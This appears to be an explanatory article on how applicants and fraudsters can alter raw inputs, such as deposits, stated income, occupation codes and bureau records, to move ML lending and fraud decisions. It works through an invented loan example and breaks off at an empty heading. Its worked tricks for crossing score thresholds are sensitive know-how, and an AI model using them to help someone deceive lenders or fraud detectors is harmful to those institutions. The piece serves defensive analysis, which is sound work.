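# Attacker-controllable inputs in feature pipelines: how manipulated raw data reaches model decisions

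## From raw data to a decision, and who can alter the data

A feature pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw inputs, such as form answers, payments or network packets, into features, the numbers a machine-learning model takes in. Banks, online shops and network operators use such models to approve loans, block card payments and flag intrusions. The people affected by these decisions supply some of the raw data, and some of them benefit from a particular outcome. Security researchers call someone who changes data to get the outcome they want an adversary. What an adversary can achieve depends on which raw inputs they can change and how the pipeline processes those inputs.

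In an engineering article for the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida writes that the problem can arise when users control some of the features and have an incentive to manipulate the model. Lending meets both conditions because applicants enter some of the data themselves, and some of them want the loan even if they are unsure they can repay it.

### One loan application, step by step

Our example is an invented lender that works entirely through a phone app. It uses five kinds of raw input: answers on a form, deposits into the applicant's bank account, behaviour in the app, a file from a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment records from many lenders), and the lender's own records of earlier loans. Real lenders use similar mixtures. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), based on fieldwork among digital lenders in Kenya, describes startups that relied on "SMS scraping", the collection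 of text messages from customers' phones, and on informal data-sharing deals, some involving sports betting. Nubank's *avalanche stack and real time streaming applications at nu* reports a 13% improvement for a model that uses customers' live behaviour in the bank's app to identify applicants unlikely to repay.

Suppose an applicant states a monthly income of 60,000 and picks "shopkeeper" from a list of occupations. With her permission, the lender fetches 90 days of bank deposits, which total 126,000. The app logs that she spent eight seconds on the screen with the repayment terms. Her bureau file shows that her oldest credit account is 14 months old, and the lender's own database holds one earlier loan, which she repaid. Together, these data are the raw input, *z*.

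The pipeline, *g*, now computes six features. It takes the logarithm of the stated income. It replaces "shopkeeper" with the share of past shopkeepers who defaulted (a rule that turns a category into numbers is an encoding). It divides the deposits by three to get a monthly mean of 42,000, which is an aggregate feature, meaning one computed over many records. The other three values pass through unchanged. The model, *f*, turns the six numbers into a score, here the estimated probability of repayment, and arrives at 0.77. The lender's decision threshold, the score at which refusal becomes approval, is 0.80, so the applicant gets a refusal. In one line:

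decision = threshold(*f*(*g*(*z*)))

In Almeida's description a separate service, the decision layer, takes the last step. A lender can therefore move the threshold without touching the model.

The applicant's score is 0.03 below the threshold. She cannot change the score or the six numbers directly, so she can only close the gap by changing the raw data, *z*.

### The record and the feature vector

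Much of the published analysis starts further along, at *g*(*z*). Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. In a feature-space attack, the adversary looks for a change δ to the feature vector that puts *f*(*g*(*z*) + δ) on the desired side of the threshold, subject to limits on which features may move and how far. In a problem-space attack, the adversary applies a series of changes *T* to the real object or record, and the pipeline then computes every feature anew, so that the outcome depends on *f*(*g*(*T*(*z*))). (Pierazzi and colleagues use other letters: φ for the pipeline and *g* for the classifier.)

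A successful feature-space attack does not automatically give the attacker a problem-space attack, because *g* can rarely be inverted. Raising the applicant's mean monthly deposit from 42,000 to 60,000 takes one edit to a feature vector, but 54,000 of extra deposits in the bank account. Many different deposit histories would produce the new mean, while some feature vectors, such as one with a negative mean deposit, match no history. Extra deposits would also change other features computed from the same account, such as the number of payments or the largest one. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features.

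They also list four constraints on any change to a real object. The adversary must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human, and the change must survive any cleaning steps before the model. The loan applicant must therefore find the money for the deposits, still receive the loan she wanted, avoid a reviewer's suspicion, and get past, for example, a filter that discards transfers between a customer's own accounts.

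*Foe for Fraud* (2025), which attacks card-fraud detectors, gives an example of the gap. The attack gets a fraudulent payment past a logistic regression model after lowering each of the features V1 to V5 by about 2.2; V1 goes from −2.14 to −4.34. These features are principal components, weighted mixtures of the original fields, and the example does not identify a purchase that would have a V1 of −4.34. The paper notes that the payment's time and amount barely changed, and concludes that the attack targets abstract features rather than transaction details. That seems doubtful for the time, which also changed by 2.2, a tiny change only relative to its original value of 48,884.

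To edit features directly, an attacker needs access inside the processing pipeline. *PhishLang* (2024), a study of phishing detection, describes this access as hard and costly to get. Phishers change the webpage instead. A feature-space attack therefore assumes access that most adversaries lack, and its results are best read as a stress test of the model.

### Who writes the data

The feature origin is the party or device that produced the raw inputs behind a feature, together with whoever checked them. Marchal, Saari and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to sort data this way in *Know Your Phish*. They asked whether the page's owner controls each part of a webpage, and whether anything outside constrains the owner's choice. A phisher can write any title and text, but can pick only a domain name that a registrar will register. Links to the genuine bank lead to addresses that someone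 else controls. The same two questions help with the lender's data, which falls into five classes.

Applicants can change data they declare themselves, such as income and occupation, by typing a different value, though they risk being asked for proof. It is easy to misjudge which features belong in this class. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists self-reported income among the values an adversary can often manipulate, and date of birth among those that stay fixed. Almeida gives a counterexample in which a health insurer grants benefits to people at high risk of heart disease and asks customers to report their own age. In the model he shows, risk climbs steeply from about age 54, and he expects dishonest customers to discover this. Although a person's date of birth never changes, the date recorded in a database may be false if it is poorly checked.

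The applicant's behaviour produces another class of data, such as which screens she opens, how long she stays on each one, and how often she pays for things. She can change all of it by acting differently. This takes effort, and changing an aggregate feature also takes time, since a new habit has to last long enough to outweigh the old records in the feature's time window.

Other people also produce some of the data. Employers and customers pay the deposits, and contacts send the text messages. To change these inputs, the applicant needs these people's cooperation or has to put up money. Intrusion detection is similar. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) classed 42 of 82 network-traffic features as attacker-controllable, on the rule that an attacker decides what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The rule is sensible but somewhat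 simplified, because a server's answers depend on the requests it receives. An attacker who sends different requests will often change the victim's side of the traffic too, but cannot choose the result.

The fourth class is data attested by third parties, mainly the bureau file. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a borrower may influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot directly edit bureau records. Borrowers can still change those records indirectly. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a practice in the United States called piggybacking, in which a company adds a paying customer, in name only, as an authorized user of a stranger's old and well-kept credit card account. Lenders there must take account of credit that spouses share, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses, so scoring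 models have traditionally treated all such accounts as the applicant's own. The paper cites an estimate that one added account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit category, although their repayment behaviour does not change. Applicants can therefore still manipulate this bureau data, but they must pay a fee to do so, whereas they can change a self-reported value just by typing a different one.

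Finally, the lender's own system records some data, such as the date an account was opened and whether earlier loans were repaid. An applicant without access to the lender's servers can change these values only by waiting, or by borrowing and repaying. Data that the app records on the phone is less secure because the applicant holds the phone, so *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* counts device metadata among the manipulable inputs.

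How much these distinctions matter depends on which features the model relies on for its predictions. Zeng and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on loan data from Lending Club and on online payment data, editing the feature vectors and correcting violations of the main validity rules after each step. They then repeated the attack with the features outside the adversary's control frozen. On the payment data, the number of valid records with a changed prediction fell from 93.7 to 4.3 (averages over three runs). On the loan data, it rose from 2,071 to 2,832. The reported rates imply about 2,830 changed predictions on the loan data with or without freezing, so the number of valid records apparently rose because freezing stopped the attack from producing invalid ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the overlap between the features an adversary can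 change and the features that predict the outcome. However, their limit on the size of each edit was uniform across features and does not represent the money or effort an edit would take.

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns an assumed cost to each possible edit of a phishing page's features and searches for the lowest-cost way past the detector. More than 80% of the evasions concentrated on three low-cost surface features. The paper also proves that where a sizeable share of pages can evade detection through a single edit of minimal cost, no classifier architecture raises the corresponding measure of robustness, so the defender has to change the features or the cost of altering them.

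### Control, knowledge and timing

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents a reinforcement-learning attack on card-fraud detectors and groups transaction features by what someone with a stolen card can see or set. The thief can set the controllable features, such as the amount, and can see but not set the known features, such as the card number. The thief can neither see nor set the unknown features, above all aggregates over the card's past payments. Reconstructing that history might require malware on the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing a card. The paper also cites earlier evidence that most fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

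Which of the three labels fits a feature depends on the adversary. The loan applicant can see her own deposits in her banking app and add to them, so she knows and partly controls an aggregate that a card thief would not know. The labels also fit badly when someone controls a feature without knowing it exists. For example, the applicant decided how long to look at the repayment terms but didn't know that the lender was timing her.

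Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, keep knowledge and control apart. The letters of their FAIL model stand for four dimensions on which adversaries differ:

- Features: which features the adversary knows, or can "read".
- Algorithm: what the adversary knows about the learning method.
- Instances: which training examples the adversary has.
- Leverage: which features the adversary can modify, or "write".

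Secrecy limits the first three but does not by itself limit leverage, since an adversary may change an undisclosed feature indirectly. However, Suciu and colleagues note that features the adversary cannot change may cancel the effect of those it can. For example, a stated income of 90,000 may not help the applicant much if deposits are 42,000 a month.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) gives a similar list and adds two elements relevant here. The first is the oracle, which is the ability to see how the system responds to an input. An applicant who gets an instant refusal and may apply again has an oracle, though a slow one. The second is manipulation depth, which distinguishes changes to raw traffic from changes to features.

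In the attacks described so far, which researchers call evasion, the adversary changes the record that a finished model is about to decide on. In poisoning, the adversary plants records in the training data so that the next model decides differently. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, tells reviewers to ask who can contribute to the training data and whether the system trains on inputs from users. The app lender's system does, because every loan it grants becomes a training example once the outcome is known. As Suciu and colleagues point out, poisoning works even when the adversary cannot change the record being decided on. However, the adversary usually cannot choose the labels. In malware detection, the engineers who train the detector assign them. In lending, the label is repayment, so anyone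 who wanted to plant good outcomes would have to take out loans and pay them back.

### Alterations that defeat their own purpose

Attackers gain nothing by altering some values, even when altering them is easy. Marchal and Szyller (2019), in *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering*, looked for gangs of fraudsters among orders at the online clothing shop Zalando. They described each order by 37 attributes covering the customer, delivery, shipping, payment and billing, and grouped orders that had many values in common. Their method treated two values as different if a single character differed. A fraudster could therefore put a typo in the street address to make an order look less like the gang's other orders, and the parcel would still arrive. But changing a digit in the card number makes the payment fail, so the fraudster gets nothing. Marchal and Szyller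 call attributes like the card number resilient, because manipulating them defeats the purpose of the fraud.

The card number is resilient to alteration, but a fraudster with a second stolen card can replace it. Marchal and Szyller's results hint at this. They found that billing and shipping details were more alike among fraudulent orders than among legitimate ones, but payment details were not. They suggest that fraudsters may use several accounts and payment methods with similar addresses. If so, the attributes that best exposed the gangs included billing and shipping details, which a typo can disguise.

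For the app lender, the number of the account that receives the loan is resilient, because a wrong digit would send the money to another account or make the transfer fail. This makes the number useful for linking applications, but it probably reveals little about repayment. The requested amount is partly resilient, because a smaller request might be approved but would bring the applicant less money. Stated income is not resilient at all, because giving a false figure doesn't reduce the value of the loan to the applicant.

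### Six features and their origins

The table shows which people and systems produce the data for each of the lender's six features. The costs are qualitative judgements, and estimating prices would require an experiment with real people.

| Feature | Origin | What the applicant can change | Kind of cost | Control and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of stated income | Applicant declares it; nobody checks | Any figure | Keystrokes, risk of discovery | Controllable |
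| Default rate of stated occupation | Applicant declares the occupation; lender's records supply the rate | The choice from the list | Keystrokes, risk of discovery | Choice controllable, rate unknown |
| Mean monthly deposit over 90 days | Other people pay in; the bank records it | Size and number of deposits, with money or helpers | Money, cooperation, time | Known, partly controllable |
| Seconds on the repayment-terms screen | Applicant's behaviour; the app records it | The whole value | Slight effort | Controllable, but its use is unknown to her |
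| Age of oldest credit account | Credit bureau attests it | Nothing directly; possibly an added account, where scoring counts authorized users | Fee | Known, indirectly controllable |
| Earlier loans repaid | Lender's system records it | Only by borrowing and repaying | Time, interest | Known |

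## What calculation shows about numerical transformations

A change in a raw value moves the features, and the features move the score. For small changes and smooth formulas, the effects of the two stages multiply:

change in score ≈ Σ (slope of the score in feature *j*) × (slope of feature *j* in the raw value) × (change in the raw value)

The sum covers every feature that depends on the raw value. The middle factor depends only on the pipeline, so anyone who has the formulas can calculate it without seeing the model. Transformations that jump, such as binning, have no useful slope, so one has to compute the feature before and after the change and compare the two values.

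### Rescaling, logarithms and ratios

Rescaling is the simplest numerical transformation. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that read tables of data, uses min–max scaling, which subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by its range, so all values lie between 0 and 1. A raw change of Δ becomes Δ/(max − min). If stated incomes in the training data run from 0 to 1,000,000, an extra 50,000 becomes 0.05. Scaling gives no protection, because a linear model trained on the smaller numbers learns a larger weight.

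Rescaling affects how to read an experiment. Suppose a researcher lets an attack move every rescaled feature by up to 0.05. If incomes in the training data range from 0 to 1,000,000, this limit allows a raw change of 50,000. Adding a single customer with an income of 10,000,000 raises the allowed change to 500,000.

A logarithm responds to proportions:

log(*x* + Δ) − log(*x*) = log(1 + Δ/*x*)

Adding 30,000 to an income of 60,000 raises the natural logarithm by 0.41, but adding it to 600,000 raises it by only 0.05. Near zero, small changes in the raw value have a large effect. Pipelines often use log(1 + *x*) so that zero has a value, and going from 0 to 99 then adds 4.6 to the feature. Someone who starts at 1,000 would have to reach about 100,000 for the same gain. The logarithm therefore limits manipulation by people who already have high values and must pay for each extra unit, as with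 deposits. It does much less to limit manipulation of stated income, because a large false figure is about as easy to enter as a small one.

Ratios can magnify a change enormously. If a feature divides *a* by *b*, adding Δ to the denominator changes it by

−*a*Δ / (*b*(*b* + Δ))

If a feature divides monthly card spending by monthly deposits, a customer who spends 200 and deposits 1,000 can lower it from 0.200 to 0.190 by depositing another 50. For a customer who spends 200 and deposits 50, the same extra deposit lowers it from 4 to 2, a change 210 times as large. Adding a constant of 500 to every denominator would shrink that second change to 0.03, but it would also obscure real differences between customers with low deposits.

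A share calculated from a small count can also change sharply with one new record. If a borrower repaid her only loan late, her on-time share is 0, and repaying a second loan on time, however small, raises it to 0.5. If a borrower has repaid ten of twenty loans on time, one more on-time repayment raises the share only from 0.50 to 0.52.

### Summaries over a window

How far one altered record can move an aggregate feature depends on the summary the feature uses. Most of the formulas have already been worked out by researchers in differential privacy, who add random noise to published statistics to hide each person's contribution. To choose the amount of noise, they need to know how far one record can move the result. Hu, Drechsler and Kim (2021), in *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, distinguish two versions of this sensitivity. Local sensitivity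 is the largest change one record can cause in the dataset at hand, which is the limit an applicant faces. Global sensitivity is the largest change one record can cause in any possible dataset of a given size, and a lender needs this figure when designing a feature for all its customers.

In the table, *n* is the number of records and *R* is the range between the lowest and highest values a record can take.

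| Summary | Largest change from one altered record |
|---|---|
| Count | 1 |
| Sum | *R* |
| Mean | *R*/*n* |
| Median | *R* in the worst dataset, often far less in a real one |
| Maximum | *R* |
| Standard deviation | *R*√(*n* − 1)/*n*, slightly under *R*/√*n* |

The entry for the standard deviation is the least obvious. If all *n* records are equal and one moves by *d*, the mean shifts by *d*/*n* and the squared deviations add up to *d*²(*n* − 1)/*n*. Dividing that sum by *n* and taking the root gives a standard deviation of *d*√(*n* − 1)/*n*. One record can therefore move the standard deviation √(*n* − 1) times as far as the mean, or about nine times as far in a window of 90 daily records. *Differential Privacy Made Easy* (Aitsam, 2022) gives the matching bound for the variance, *R*²(*n* − 1)/*n*², which fits a variance that divides by *n*. With the *n* − 1 in Aitsam's own definition,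 the bound becomes *R*²/*n*, whose root is the *R*/√*n* in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2020).

All these bounds except the one for the count need a finite *R*, which raw data often lack. *Summation and Average Queries*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates this with coffee sales, where a single sale could add $1 or $10,000 to the total.

The bound on the count applies to each record, so it offers little protection if an adversary can easily create records. *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier card-fraud detector that uses both the average amount and the number of transactions. Suppose an account has received six payments averaging 1,000, and a further 3,000 brings the total to 9,000. If the 3,000 arrives in one payment, the count rises to 7 and the average payment rises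 to about 1,286. If it arrives in thirty payments of 100, the count rises to 36 and the average payment falls to 250.

Unequal weights make a summary easier to control. If a pipeline gives the latest month half the weight in an average, an extra 3,000 in that month raises the feature by 1,500, compared with 500 in a plain six-month mean. *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (Quiring, 2021) traces attacks on image scaling to the same cause. Vision systems usually shrink pictures before passing them to the model, and many shrinking algorithms give most of the weight to a few pixels and ignore others. An attacker who alters only the heavily weighted pixels can change what the shrunken copy shows while the full-size picture looks almost the same. In Quiring's example, a "do not enter" sign becomes a "no parking" sign when shrunk. The attack works whatever model comes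 next, because it exploits the scaling step.

### Six months of deposits

Suppose an applicant's account received monthly deposits of 900, 1,000, 1,000, 1,100, 1,000 and 1,000 over six months. If she also deposits 3,000 of her own money in the last month, that month's total rises to 4,000. She can withdraw the money afterwards because the features count only deposits.

The total rises from 6,000 to 9,000, the mean from 1,000 to 1,500, and the maximum from 1,100 to 4,000. The median is the middle of the sorted values, or the average of the third and fourth when there are six. It stays at 1,000 because the altered month only moves to the end of the sorted list. The standard deviation rises from 58 to 1,120, close to the 1,118 that the formula gives for five equal months and one that is 3,000 higher.

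The next table continues the example by adding 3,000 to more months, working backwards from the latest.

| Months altered | Mean | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 58 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,120 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 4,000 | 1,415 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,100 | 1,534 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 1,450 |

The median barely moves when the adversary manipulates two months, then catches up with the mean at the third. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, measures this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone must corrupt to move a statistic without limit. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to Hodges in 1967 and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in 1983. If the adversary replaces existing records, the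 breakdown point is 1/*n* for the mean and ⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋/*n* for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. With six months of data, the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation each break down after one corrupted month, and the median after three.

If the adversary adds records instead, the median's breakdown point is 1/2, so the false records must be as numerous as the genuine ones. The choice of record therefore matters. A median over monthly totals breaks down only once the applicant has altered three separate months. If an account has six genuine payments, a median over individual payments breaks down after six extra ones, which could all arrive on the same day.

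A statistic with a high breakdown point can still change a lot when one record changes. *Differentially Private Naive Bayes Classifier using Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) gives the example of the values 0, 0 and 1, whose median moves from 0 to 1 if one of the zeros is changed to 1. The size of the possible shift depends on the gap between the median and its neighbours in the sorted list, as Hu and colleagues' formula for the local sensitivity shows. Our applicant's deposits cluster around 1,000, so her gaps are small. A freelancer who receives 3,000 every second month has a median of 1,500. If he puts 3,000 into one empty month, the median doubles to 3,000, while the mean rises only from 1,500 to 2,000. The median can therefore be easier to move than the mean for people with irregular earnings.

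The breakdown point also does not distinguish between raising a statistic and lowering it. The minimum has a low breakdown point because a single very low record can pull it down without limit. But a loan applicant wants to look richer, and to raise her lowest month above some level, she must raise every month below that level. The minimum is therefore harder to raise than the median for someone who can only add deposits.

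### Carrying the deposits into a score

Suppose the applicant's other features contribute 0.67 to her score and the deposit feature adds 0.10 for every 1,000. With a mean of 1,000, she scores 0.77, below the lender's threshold of 0.80. The 3,000 deposit raises the mean to 1,500 and her score to 0.82, so the lender approves the loan. If the pipeline uses the median, her score stays at 0.77 and the lender refuses the loan.

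However, she only needs to raise the deposit feature to 1,300, not move it without limit. With the mean, that takes 1,800 of extra deposits, in one month or spread over several. With the maximum, it takes 300 in the last month, though this comparison is rough because a model trained on the maximum would probably give it a different weight. With the median, she can raise deposits in each of the last three months to 1,600, which takes at most 600 a month, and she can reuse the same 600 each time. The mean also requires 600 a month over three months. Over four months, the median requires at most 300 a month, while the mean requires 450.

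So in this example the median protects the lender against an applicant in a hurry, but a patient applicant may find the median cheaper to move than the mean. Separate experiments cover the timing of changes within a window and the costs to real people of different summaries of the same behaviour.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces every value below a lower bound with that bound and every value above an upper bound with the upper one. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* lists clipping, also called clamping, as a way to limit the sensitivity of sums and averages. A change to the input passes through in full until the value reaches a bound, and has no further effect beyond it. With clipping, the designer chooses the range *R* in the sensitivity formulas.

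The effect of clipping depends on where in the pipeline it happens. If the lender caps each month's deposits at 2,000 before averaging, the altered month counts as 2,000 and the mean rises to 1,167 instead of 1,500. If it caps only the finished mean at 2,000, the mean stays at 1,500. A cap on each payment, applied before the monthly total, would also have no effect on money split into payments below the cap.

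The choice of bounds matters just as much. The credit-default pipeline in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* can clip extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which reflect what is unusual across the whole customer base. If one monthly total in a hundred exceeds 20,000, the cap is 20,000, and our applicant can quadruple her deposits without reaching it. Almeida recommends floor and ceiling functions for features such as age, but claims only that they keep the damage within the permitted range, since attackers may still change the value. In his insurance example, where predicted risk climbs from about age 54, a ceiling of 100 would hardly help.

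NIST advises setting the cap as low as possible while altering very few data points, because a cap that is too low destroys information. With a monthly cap of 1,200, the applicant's mean would rise only to 1,033, but the lender could no longer tell a customer who earns 1,300 from one who earns 13,000.

### Both sides of binning

Binning sorts a number into one of several intervals and passes on only the interval. *Boosting KNNClassifier Performance with Opposition-Based Data Transformation* (2025) lists equal-width bins, equal-frequency bins (each holding about the same number of records) and bins that the designer sets by hand. It says binning reduces the impact of small fluctuations but can lose information. Carminati and colleagues mention a fraud detector that splits real-valued attributes into intervals and gives the model a yes-or-no variable for each interval.

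Suppose the lender sorts mean monthly deposits into bins with edges at 800, 1,200 and 1,600. The bin from 800 up to 1,200 adds 0.10 to the score and the bin from 1,200 up to 1,600 adds 0.14, which are the values the linear score would give at the middle of each bin. An applicant who raises her mean from 900 to 1,190 gains nothing, but raising it from 1,190 to 1,210 adds 0.04, which takes her score from 0.77 to 0.81 and changes the decision from refusal to approval. That last increase takes 120 of extra deposits in a single month. Under the linear score, it would have taken her from 0.789 to 0.791, and she would still have been refused.

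Whether binning reduces fluctuations depends on whether they are random or deliberate. If an applicant's mean lies at a random point in the lower bin, adding 20 to it has a 20/400, or 5%, chance of crossing the edge. Crossing adds 0.04 to the score, so the average gain is 0.002, the same as with the linear score. Binning therefore doesn't change the average effect of a small change, but concentrates it on applicants near an edge. Random noise rarely crosses an edge, but an applicant who knows where the edge is can aim to cross it.

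Equal-frequency bins make this more common, because they are narrowest where customers are most numerous, so more people find themselves a short step below an edge. Wider bins leave fewer people near an edge but make each crossing worth more. (Experimenters have also tried binning as a defence, with results that belong among the countermeasures.)

### One edit, several features

Besides changing the mean, total, maximum and standard deviation of the deposits, the 3,000 has side effects on other features computed from them. The logarithm of the mean rises by 0.41, the ratio of a monthly instalment of 300 to mean deposits falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the ratio of the latest month to the six-month mean rises from 1.0 to 2.7.

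Sometimes these side effects work against her. Suppose the model also subtracts 0.05 for every 1,000 of standard deviation, because irregular income predicts missed payments. She still starts at 0.77. The single large deposit now adds 0.050 through the mean and subtracts 0.053 through the standard deviation, leaving her at 0.767, slightly worse off than before.

The applicant can avoid the penalty on standard deviation by adding 500 to each of the six months. This raises the mean to 1,500 and leaves the standard deviation at 58, so her score reaches 0.82. A single record can easily raise the standard deviation, but this helps the lender here because the applicant wants to keep it low. With the penalty, the manipulation takes six months instead of one transfer, although the penalty also affects honest people with seasonal work.

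### Thresholds inside tree models

A lender that removes its bins may still have edges, because many credit and fraud models consist of decision trees. These trees sort records by a series of comparisons, such as whether mean deposits exceed 1,204. The output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one. The training algorithm sets the thresholds by comparing the possible splits on all features and keeping the one that best separates the classes, as *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains. Most such algorithms ignore how far the records lie from the threshold.

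Chen and colleagues illustrate the consequence with ten data points and two features. The best split on one feature classifies eight points correctly, and a split on the other classifies seven. Ordinary training picks the more accurate split. But all ten points lie so close to that split's threshold that small changes can cause every point to be misclassified, reducing accuracy from 0.8 to 0. Under changes of the same size, the other split keeps its accuracy of 0.7. The example is artificial, but the ordinary training objective would not steer a lender's model away from the fragile split.

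Boosted models add up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. As an input changes, the score therefore moves in mostly small steps, with larger ones where several trees have thresholds close together.

Rescaling and logarithms make almost no difference to a tree because they keep the values in the same order. A threshold at 1,204 becomes a threshold at log(1,204), and the applicant needs practically the same amount of money to cross it. Clipping and binning do matter, because they merge values that the tree could otherwise separate.

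Designers usually choose transformations for accuracy, but with some newer models the choice affects accuracy less. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 26 kinds of feature engineering, including logarithms, scaling and binning, on models pretrained on many tables. For each dataset, they picked the best of the 26 after seeing the results. For classification with the oldest version of the TabPFN model, the best transformation improved the macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over classes, by a median of 1.21 percentage points. With version 3, the median improvement was only 0.25 points. The typical transformation either didn't improve performance or made it worse. A lender using such a model could therefore choose its transformations mainly by how well they resist manipulation. However, the study covered only 13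 datasets of at most 1,538 rows. It also began from finished tables, so it did not test whether replacing a mean of raw payments with a median would reduce accuracy.

### Importance and ease of manipulation

Teams often begin a security review by ranking features by importance, which is how much each one contributes to the model's predictions, usually averaged over the training data. In the formula at the start of this section, importance relates mainly to the slope of the score. It does not measure the slope of the feature in the raw value or the cost of changing that value. The age of the oldest credit account may rank first even though the applicant can do little to change it this month, while a deposit feature halfway down the ranking may let anyone with 3,000 to spare move the score by 0.05. Almeida therefore has teams determine separately which features matter most, which ones users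 can exploit, and in which direction each one pushes the score.

Feature importance is also a poor guide to decisions. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that a feature with a large weight in a prediction may have no effect on the decision. In its credit example, income and loan amount are the two most important features behind a refusal, but the weights do not show whether changing one or even both would reverse it. That depends on how far the applicant's score is from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, an applicant at 0.79 needs only 0.01 more, which a low-ranked feature may supply, while for an applicant at 0.40 even the top-ranked feature may not be enough.

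A more direct approach is to compute how far each feature must move. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) model a game in which a surveyor trains a formula for house prices and owners then misreport their houses to get a higher valuation. Because the simulated owners change the original features, such as the distance to the nearest station, the solution shows how much each one had to change. They suggest treating a feature as vulnerable if a minor change misleads the model, and as more resilient if a large change is needed. In a linear formula with weight *w* on a feature, changing that feature alone by *v*/*w* moves the valuation by *v*.

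Without a limit, every owner would claim to live next to the station, so Benfield and colleagues require the false description to stay similar to the true one. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. Multiplying every number by the same factor does not change this angle, so an owner who doubled the floor area, the number of rooms and every other figure would get the same similarity score as one who told the truth.

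## What calculation shows about categories and missing values

An adversary can adjust a stated income slightly but can only swap one occupation for another. The model's output therefore has no slope with respect to a category, and the adversary's gain depends on the numbers that the encoding assigns to the old and new categories.

Some people already choose categories to get a better price. MoneySavingExpert's *Car Insurance Job Picker* is a public tool that helps drivers find another truthful job title with a lower premium. MoneyWeek's *Is your job title increasing your car insurance costs?* cites the tool and reports that a journalist can pay significantly less as "Editorial Staff" and almost double as "Newsreader". The consumer group Which? cites a finding by the comparison site GoCompare that a quarter of people give false answers, for example about their job, to try to get better terms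 on financial products. Lying can lead to a rejected claim or a cancelled policy, but those penalties don't deter a journalist from choosing "Editorial Staff" when that title is also true.

### One-hot and ordinal codes

Suppose the app lender has 1,000 past loans, of which 10% ended in default. Accountants took 200 of them and defaulted on 4%, drivers took 300 (14%), shopkeepers 400 (11%) and teachers 100 (6%). No florist has ever applied.

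One-hot encoding creates a column for each category and puts a 1 in the column that applies.

| Occupation | accountant | driver | shopkeeper | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Florist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear model gives each column a weight. Let the weight be the overall default rate minus the group's own rate, so +0.06 for accountants, −0.04 for drivers, −0.01 for shopkeepers and +0.04 for teachers. Our applicant, a shopkeeper who scores 0.77, gains 0.05 by picking "teacher" and passes the threshold of 0.80. (An attack on the feature vector could also put a 1 in two columns at once, which no honest pipeline would produce.)

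If the form accepts free text, she can also invent an occupation. By default, *OneHotEncoder* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, raises an error when given an unseen category. The designer can have it encode the category as all zeros instead, as in the florist's row. All zeros add nothing to the score, so entering "florist" moves the applicant from 0.77 to 0.78.

However, some pipelines drop one of the columns because the others determine it. All zeros then represent both an unknown category and the dropped one, as scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data* points out. If the lender drops the first occupation in alphabetical order, the model treats every invented occupation as "accountant". The applicant's score rises by 0.07 to 0.84, and she gets the loan.

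Ordinal encoding gives each category an integer, often in alphabetical order.

| Occupation | Code |
|---|---|
| Blank | −1 |
| Accountant | 0 |
| Driver | 1 |
| Shopkeeper | 2 |
| Teacher | 3 |
| Florist (unseen) | 4 |

The designer picks the codes for blanks and unseen values. According to scikit-learn's documentation, many models will treat these integers as ordered, although the order is usually arbitrary. Decision trees handle this better than linear models because they can split the codes at several points. But they place their thresholds between values that occur in the training data. If that data contains no blanks and no unseen occupations, no threshold separates −1 from 0, or 4 from 3. The trees then treat a blank (−1) as an accountant (0) and a florist (4) as a teacher (3). Accountants and teachers happen to have the lowest default rates.

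### Frequency encoding

Frequency encoding replaces a category with its share of the records.

| Occupation | Code |
|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.20 |
| Driver | 0.30 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 0.10 |
| Florist (unseen) | 0 |

Two categories with equal shares become indistinguishable. An invented occupation gets the value 0, and a tree model will group it with the rarest known category, which here is teachers.

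An adversary can also change the code of a category without changing what any applicant types. Suppose the lender counts all applications, including refused ones, and updates the shares without retraining the model. About 200 extra applications under other occupations would lower the drivers' share from 0.30 to 0.25, halfway to the accountants' original 0.20. This works even if nobody repays a loan, because the shares don't depend on loan outcomes.

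### Target encoding and planted accounts

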